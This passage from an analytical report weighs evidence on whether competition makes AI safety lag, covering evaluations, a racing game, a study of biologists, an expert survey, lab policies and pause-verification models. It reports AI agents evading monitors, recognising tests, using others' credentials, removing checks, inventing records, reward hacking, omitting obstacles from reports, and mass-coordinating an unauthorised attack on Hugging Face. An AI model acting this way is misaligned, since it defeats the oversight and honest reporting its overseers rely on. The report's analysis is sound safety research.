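Safety work might lag behind AI capability simply because safety research is harder, in which case a developer with no rivals would have the same problem. Evidence of a lag is therefore not enough to show that competition caused it. That evidence comes mostly from tests of AI models, while the evidence about the cause comes from an online game, a study of biologists, expert opinion and the conduct of AI companies.

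### Signs that safety work is falling behind

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that time horizons double about every four months, a rate that would increase them eightfold in a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

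Several signs of safety have worsened. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A monitor that can rely on this reasoning may stop an agent before it does harm. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI had already found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model harder to monitor. In November 2026, it admitted that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

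According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI said in December that models get better at recognising tests with each generation. Stronger models more easily notice invented data or obstacles that seem planted to provoke them, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. If a model changes its behaviour when it detects a test, its developer may overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use.

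*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper on research for OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations in the logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They wrote that they were in a test in 57 to 84 percent of the test runs, compared with 5 to 24 percent of the real ones. This is the opposite of what many people fear, which is that models behave well only when they detect a test.

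Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference by itself, but how the model classified the test's purpose mattered much more. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent when they classified it as being about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their match between tests and real situations is approximate and that six models are a small sample.

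The result is reassuring about the models but not about the tests, because a rising safety score may only mean that models have become better at guessing what a test is for. Suppose one generation of models guesses the purpose correctly in half of its runs and takes the test to be about malicious instructions in the rest. At the success rates above, it would score 42 percent. If the next generation guessed correctly in 90 percent of its runs, it would score 57 percent, even if it was no safer in real use.

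Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search its models for faults. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. These cases show that advanced models still fail in serious ways, but not that failures have become more common, since OpenAI may have become better at finding them.

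Outside experts also think the industry is unprepared. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, published its latest safety index. Seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole still did badly on existential threats. The index covers governance and transparency, so it partly measures what companies promise and disclose rather than how their models behave.

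There is also evidence that safety work could keep up. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a result on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the work of alignment researchers. If this approach works on a large scale, better models will speed up safety research too. But they will also speed up capability research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. Safety work would keep up only if automation helped it at least as much as it helped capability research. That may be difficult, because AI systems make the fastest progress on problems where a program can check the answer, and good automatic checks for safety are hard to build.

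### Why capability and safety have no common scale

Fudenberg and Koh's model subtracts a safety threshold from the leading firm's capability. Nobody can do this calculation for real AI systems, because researchers measure capability in hours of human work and safety with failure rates, expert grades and incident reports.

Even for a single type of failure, different measures can give conflicting answers. Suppose an agent does one-hour tasks this year and takes an unauthorised action in one task out of 1,000. Next year its successor does eight-hour tasks, takes an unauthorised action in one out of 2,000, and does four times as many tasks. The rate per task has halved, but the number of tasks with an unauthorised action has doubled.

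| Measure | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per task | Half as many |
| Unauthorised actions per hour of human work replaced | One sixteenth as many |
| Total unauthorised actions | Twice as many |

An engineer could cite the second row as evidence of great progress, while the organisations whose systems the agent breaks into would care more about the third. None of the rows measures how much damage each unauthorised action does, and that damage probably increases as agents become more capable.

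People can also disagree about what an unchanged score means. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean safety is falling behind, because as models improve, they need to be safer and the tests become more misleading. The first reason is sound if stronger models are more dangerous. The second is less certain, since Hsu and Arnesen found that a misleading test can make a model look worse than it is.

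Monitoring and testing are therefore becoming harder while capability is growing quickly, but nobody can say how wide the gap is. These trends do not show that competition is the cause, since a company with no rivals would also find it harder to test a model that recognises when it is being tested.

### A race in the laboratory

An ideal experiment would give some AI developers rivals and others none, then compare their safety work. Nobody can do this with real companies, so for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built an online game with rules similar to those of Han's earlier model.

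Two participants play technology companies and choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. As in the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, an unsafe choice moves a company one and a half times as far as a safe one, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices also earn more per round. From the fifth round onward, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units of money, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

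The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all of its earnings. The chance of a setback equals a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that made unsafe choices in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

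The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 choices that 338 of them made from the second round onward. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: participants would make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task would predict unsafe choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

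The level of risk may have made so little difference partly because the rules rewarded even a slight lead so heavily. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses safe development. A participant who does the same shares the prize and finishes with 59 units. A participant who makes just one unsafe choice wins the whole prize unless there is a setback. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and the participant can expect about 99 units. With a maximum of 60 percent, the expected total rises only to about 103.

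Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, which suggests that a low enough risk encourages it. (One caption in the paper reverses the comparison between the groups.) But the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of risk was not statistically significant.

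#### How participants responded to their rivals

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had made one in the previous round. A participant with an otherwise even chance of choosing unsafe development would then have about a 64 percent chance of doing so. In other versions of the analysis, the ratio ranged from about 1.3 to 2.4, and the lowest estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

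Being behind also mattered, but this finding is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both participants had just made safe choices, each step of a lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the researchers took account of how each participant had played in the first round. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. Unsafe choices also put people in front, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it.

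Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe. That would require a comparison group whose members developed the same technology without a rival. The experiment does suggest that people in a race respond to each other, and the same pattern means they were more likely to choose safely after a rival had. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this association may not be causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

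They also simulated players who copy successful strategies. The strategy that did best began with an unsafe choice when the maximum risk was 60 percent and a safe one when it was 90 percent, and copied the rival after that. The simulation matched the real participants most closely when success had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it gives only modest support to the idea that strategic calculation explains their behaviour.

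#### Why private risk is different

A setback in the game hurts only the company that was unsafe, as in Han's earlier model. If a disaster hurt everyone, selfish people would probably make more unsafe choices, because being careful would not protect them from a reckless rival. But some participants might be more careful if their choices could hurt someone else, so the experiment could understate or overstate how often people would make unsafe choices in a dangerous AI race.

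The small stakes are another reason for caution. A disaster matters less to someone playing for £2 than to a company, and executives also answer to staff, investors and regulators. The Future of Life Institute helped fund Han's work, although the researchers did report that their own predictions had failed.

### Races between biologists

Research on real scientists provides better evidence that racing lowers quality. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the team that publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied these biologists using an objective measure of quality, which AI safety lacks. The measure came from the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data.

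Hill and Stein used facts that scientists would have known beforehand, such as the number of existing papers about a protein, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They then compared high-potential structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with low-potential ones at the 10th. Teams were 60 percent more likely to race each other to solve the high-potential structures. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, but the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

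Hill and Stein tested whether important structures were lower in quality because they were harder to solve, rather than because of competition. Controlling for complexity hardly changed the results. They also looked at structural genomics groups, federally funded scientists whose job is to add a wide variety of structures to the database rather than publish first. If difficulty were the explanation, the link between importance and low quality should have been just as strong for these groups, but it was weaker.

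Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is much stronger evidence than the online game that competition causes people to cut corners, because it includes a comparison group under less competitive pressure.

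In biology, other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by producing better versions of the same structures. But this usually required a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. A developer that lost control of a dangerous AI system might not get a second attempt. That would make haste more dangerous in AI than in biology, but it also gives AI developers a stronger reason to be careful. The biologists also usually could not see how far their rivals had got, while AI companies regularly reveal their progress by releasing models.

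### What experts believe about competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give their views anonymously, read each other's reasons and can change their answers in later rounds. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and covered risks over the next five years.

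The experts rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. On average, they put the chance that these dynamics will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if governments and companies take no new measures, and at 7 percent with practical, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, so 16.6 percent is not an estimate of the chance of mass death alone.

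The fall to 7 percent might mean that the experts consider competition easier to control than some other dangers. Their average for dangerous AI capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5 to 12 percent. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the practical measures, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

The survey provides little evidence about whether competition harms safety, because the description the experts read already said that it did. The description defined the risk as a race in which rapid development increases the chance that developers release unsafe systems, and the experts judged how serious this would be.

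They may also be more worried than their colleagues, since some volunteered for the survey and each rated only risks in their own areas of expertise. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consists of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. The study is also not entirely separate from the research on racing games, because The Anh Han is one of its many co-authors.

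### Promises that depend on rivals

Company safety policies provide more direct evidence about competition because some mention rivals. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

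In 2025, OpenAI made its safety policy partly conditional on what other developers do. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

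These conditions limit how far safety standards could fall. If every developer followed the same rule, none could undercut the others. But one careless developer without such a rule could still lead the rest to lower their standards until they were only slightly safer than that developer.

Both policies show that competition affects how much safety companies are willing to promise, but not that either company has used its new freedom to neglect safety. A company may also find it convenient to blame rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway, for example to increase revenue. Companies have weakened other promises too. Krishan reports that the Future of Life Institute's index found companies reversing bans on military use and changing their red lines.

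In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes commitments to internal controls and independent assessments. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the accord's commitments don't go much further than what leading developers had already promised. Competition law may also discourage companies from slowing down together. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly.

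### Rivals with very different results

Early results from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI safety, show large differences in how models behave, which suggests that competition has not forced every developer down to the same standard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often each model exploited a loophole to score well without properly completing the task, a behavior called reward hacking.

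| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on this test. This fits the idea that leading companies can take more care over safety while those behind skimp on it, but there are other explanations. Leading companies may have more skilled staff, and Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper line. Two of Google's stronger models did best on another Gray Swan test, which measures whether attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3 percent of the time.

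GPT-6.2 Astra's excellent score also calls for some caution because the model shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Even so, the differences in the table are too large for competition alone to explain. Companies in the same market still seem to have considerable freedom in how safe they make their models. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that publishing such comparisons will start a "race to the top" on safety.

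### Pauses, delays and quick returns

AI companies also held back several times in 2026, so competition does not always force them to move as fast as possible. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking ability could reach the company's "critical" level.

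After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

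These decisions show that a company can stop even when rivals are close, but the pauses were short. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 8 percent in two weeks, and OpenAI did not stop all of its work during that time. A company that expects to lose so little can pause even if it is unwilling to give up its place in the race.

OpenAI ended its September pause in frontier AI training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had tightened security, cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Three weeks later, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from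 monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but it had resumed training before they could verify the repairs.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not keep a successor off the market for long either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay worked as intended if the company had fixed the fault that held back the earlier model. But OpenAI had found in its own tests that the new model was sometimes better at evading monitoring and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The company strengthened its monitoring and released the model despite these findings.

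All of these pauses and delays followed an incident or a worrying test result. None happened simply because a company was waiting for safety research to catch up. This suggests that developers will slow down for a danger they can see, but it is weak evidence that they would slow down for one they only suspect.

Restraint may also spread between rivals. Participants in the online game tended to follow a rival's safe choices. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's decision to release Astra first to a limited group with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to its Mythos model. But OpenAI was also trying to regain the initiative, and it promised paying ChatGPT customers access within days.

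### Was haste behind the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was probably to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

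This is strong evidence that capabilities had advanced faster than controls at a leading developer. OpenAI's safeguards did not contain the agents, and the company did not realise until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that they had probably carried it out. In a later review of its models' activity, OpenAI also informed more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity involving its agents.

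The attack is much weaker evidence of haste. It happened during a test rather than after a rushed release, and testing for dangerous abilities is part of safety work. To blame competition, investigators would need evidence that OpenAI had skipped or shortened a precaution because it was worried about a rival. METR's study of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together cannot show why the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI may have been in a hurry, but it may also have failed to imagine that so many agents would cooperate.

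AISI acknowledges that an incident also occurred in its own testing. AISI is a government institute with no product to rush to market, so the incident suggests that AI agents can misbehave in tests even when the testers face no commercial pressure. Competition could still be a cause, because AISI tests models made by competing companies, and the fault may lie in how those companies trained them.

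Better evidence may come from outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that access might learn whether managers shortened a test after a rival announced a new model, or refused safety researchers' requests for more time.

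## Where reducing one risk raises the other

A government that slows its AI companies gives safety researchers more time, but a rival that keeps going may overtake it. Many proposals for restraint similarly reduce one risk while raising another, because unsafe development, arms buildups, preventive attacks and fielding systems before they are ready have different causes.

### The proposals of 2026

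On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They argue that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for coordination later.

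Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. It proposed outside evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. It also proposed coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, two steps that depend on competitors and governments.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the race to continue, since each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. If the audits made safety research more productive, racing labs in the model would speed up and lose 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Turning the accord into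 law would make its controls compulsory but still let each company choose its pace.

The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command. These measures address safety and misunderstandings rather than the pace of development.

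### Slowing down alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six.

If the gap is G, the follower closes a share δ of it each month by copying, and its own research adds a fixed amount a, it catches a stopped leader after

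ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

Suppose a follower is 10 units behind, copies 10 percent of the remaining gap each month and gains another 0.25 units a month from its own research. It starts by closing 1.25 units a month, which would put it eight months behind at that pace, but it needs 16 months to catch up. A follower that closed 1.25 units a month entirely through its own research would need only eight. Slowing down unilaterally therefore gives a leader much more time when its rival relies on copying. Gan's estimate that copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from fitting the model to assumed dates, not from measuring any country.

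The effect of a slowdown also depends on its form. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the start and keeps doing safety research. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance to 97 percent, because it slows the leader near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and lets the follower reach the same level. Without a rival, the ceiling would lower the chance from 75 to 65 percent.

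These figures assume that the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them completes its takeoff. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The case for one country slowing down on its own therefore depends heavily on whether the first country to finish could protect everyone from the other's AI.

Rules for domestic companies have the same problem. The common rule that cut the risk to 6 percent among competing labs would let a foreign follower overtake them after about 13.6 months. If American companies coordinated, the United States could therefore lose its lead unless China slowed down as well.

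A slowdown's effect on the chance of war is harder to predict. A rival has less reason to attack a leader that has stopped advancing its AI, but the leader may start to fear that it will be weaker later. It might buy other weapons to make up for its shrinking lead. Its officers might also rush AI into military service, although they would have fewer new models to rush.

### Verifying restraint on both sides

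If both countries pause, neither gives up its position. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk in Gan's scenario to 7 percent, or to 79 percent if the danger lasts until both have finished. But each country needs to know that the other has stopped, and inspectors can check different things for weapons, computing power and safety work.

#### Weapons

Governments have decades of practice counting missiles. An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, treated gathering information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time as separate tasks. AI makes gathering information harder. An inspector can count drones, but cannot tell from the outside whether a software update will let them choose targets without a pilot. Limits on the number of weapons are easier to verify than limits on their autonomy.

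#### Training compute

Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which inspectors can physically examine. In Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and companies would train models only in audited data centres.

Gan examines when two countries would accept such inspections. In the example, a race is worth 1.0 to each country, cooperation is worth 2.5, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in a race. If the probability of timely discovery is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so each country complies if p is at least 32 percent.

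Inspectors must discover cheating before the cheater catches up. At the start of the pause, they have 12 months to do so. But both countries keep installing chips, so a cheater who starts later catches up faster. Inspectors have 8.6 months if the cheating starts after 12 months of pausing, and 5.7 months if it starts after 24, even though neither country's best model has changed. To keep the same chance of discovering cheating in time, they need more frequent checks, which cost more. After 18.9 months of pausing, the cost exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

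| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. The mechanism applies more generally, and it suggests that a long pause should also limit the growth of computing power or tighten inspections over time. A rule requiring inspectors to find violations within a year would be adequate at first but too slow a year later.

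Deterrence is also a modest standard, because a 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating unattractive on average but still leaves a country that cheats anyway with a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start, which is more than three times as much as either country would pay for.

Rivals that are closer together have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement to begin at the basic monitoring cost.

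Cheating is also harder to deter when the race itself is very dangerous. With the risks in Gan's own takeoff scenario, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than resume the race, so its threat to resume would not be credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

All this assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. In the main example, the leader would finish its takeoff first even if it did nothing until its scheduled restart, so a government that cared only about finishing first would have little reason to fear the follower's cheating.

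#### Safety practice

Inspectors could check what share of a lab's chips goes to safety research, but the lab decides which work to label as safety. They could also test the lab's models, though models increasingly recognise tests. The White House accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. It also does not require companies to publish the results, which limits how much one company can learn about another's precautions.

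### What chip controls do to a rival

Export controls on chips slow a rival's own research. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Development risk falls, from 29 to 24 percent, only if the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause.

The controls could also make a mutual pause easier or harder to sustain. Research capacity in the model doubles every year, so losing a quarter of it would set the follower back five months and extend the agreement from month 18.9 to about month 23.9. But the controls might also persuade both countries that the leader would do better in an open race. If the leader's expected share of control rose from 50 to 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and this change alone would end the agreement at month 10.8. With both effects, the agreement would end at about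 month 15.8, three months sooner than without controls.

Chip controls may also raise the chance of a preventive attack. In the earlier two-year example, a state fought only if it expected its chance of winning to fall far enough, and chip controls could make it expect a steeper fall. A rival might also build more weapons that don't need advanced chips. The *Global Times*'s hostile reaction to Amodei's proposal suggests that chip controls can make offers of restraint look insincere.

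Export controls can also restrain a country's own firms. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US controls. The US government therefore has some power to stop a model, although it used that power to keep technology from foreigners rather than to control the pace of development.

### Keeping methods secret and progress visible

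Better security makes copying harder. If it halved the rate at which discoveries reach the follower, the leader in Gan's model could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent. This gain is larger than the one from chip controls mainly because the assumed change is larger. With a six-month lead, a 10 percent cut in either copying or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the pause.

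Secrecy hinders restraint when it hides how fast a country is moving, as the models of hidden capabilities showed. A company could in principle let inspectors see how many chips it uses for training without revealing its algorithms, but this is hard in practice because an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is training may also learn something about how to train it. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control agreements are rare because the transparency they need can threaten security. Gan's game counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the risk to security, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

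Companies face a similar choice about reporting failures. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that disclosure can make everyone safer, but the company that discloses bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers.

Hidden progress can also lead a suspicious rival to buy more weapons and deploy AI early. It could make preventive attacks less likely or more likely, since a rival will not attack a project it doesn't know about but may attack in a panic if it discovers one late.

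### Limits on military AI

The United States and China could agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and to test autonomous weapons thoroughly before using them. If both complied, their forces would be less likely to start a war by mistake, and each would have fewer new weapons to fear. The agreement would not limit which models companies could train.

The agreement would also do little to avert a preventive attack. A government that fears the economic and military power a rival might get from superintelligence would still have a reason to attack the data centre where the rival trains it, even if the rival has promised to keep it out of missiles.

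Commercial progress could also undermine the military limits. With arrangements like the Pentagon's 30-day rule, a country could break an agreement quickly, and the AI it could deploy would improve every year. A long pause has a similar problem, because each side's ability to cheat grows even while it visibly complies. Limits on military AI would last longer if they covered physical equipment and command procedures, which are slower to change than software.

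### Sharing safety research

Gan considers a pause in which both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. For a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. It also makes cooperation more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

The calculation assumes that safety research never makes AI more capable, which is doubtful because safety and quality are hard to separate. But if research capacity doubles every year, shared safety work would have to make the follower's own research about 46 percent faster to cancel the extra 6.6 months from the agreement. Shared training methods might do that, but shared test methods and incident reports, which are close to what Bessent described, seem unlikely to.

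Zhang and Du argue that the United States could benefit from this narrow cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain an AI-enabled cyberattack before it spreads through software that everyone uses.

Making AI safer could increase other dangers. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, modest safety improvements encouraged states to use a technology more boldly, and armed forces might react the same way. A rival would worry less about an AI system escaping its developers' control, but more about those developers successfully using it to dominate others.

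### Would restraint protect the leading companies?

A rule that slows every company equally also leaves their ranking unchanged. The joint rule in Gan's model serves only the labs' combined payoff, much as a cartel's rule would. It would shift computing power from research to customers, who could use existing models more but would wait longer for better ones. Because Gan's model has no prices, it cannot show whether customers would be better off overall.

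Smaller developers have reason to be suspicious. In August, the White House discussed the regulation of frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the resulting rules were private. Before the July letter, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. A crackdown would make theft harder, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

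Gan also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring on the possibility that the accord raises antitrust concerns, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

This objection is a good reason to publish the rules, exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier, and have a public body set the pace. Restraint may still be necessary, because a rule can enrich the leading firms and also prevent a disaster. But preventing a disaster and limiting the power of those firms may conflict. In several models of AI races, risk rises with the number of competitors, so keeping the frontier open to newcomers could make development more dangerous, while keeping them out would leave a few companies with more power.

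### Five measures and four routes

In the table, "supported" means a formal model backs the effect, "argued" means the claim rests on reasoning alone, and "unknown" means there are good reasons to expect an effect in either direction. All the supported effects concern unsafe development, and the evidence for them comes from models with assumed numbers, not from the results of real policies.

| Measure | Unsafe development | Arms buildup | Preventive attack | Premature fielding |
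|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country slows down | Supported: lower if it pauses early, higher if it slows late | Argued: higher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chip export controls | Supported: lower if the leader uses the time to pause | Argued: higher | Argued: higher | Unknown |
| Secrecy | Supported: lower by preventing copying, higher by hindering restraint | Argued: higher | Unknown | Argued: higher |
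| Limits on military AI | Argued: little change | Argued: lower | Argued: little change | Argued: lower |
| Joint safety research | Supported: lower if little capability spreads | Argued: little change | Unknown | Unknown |
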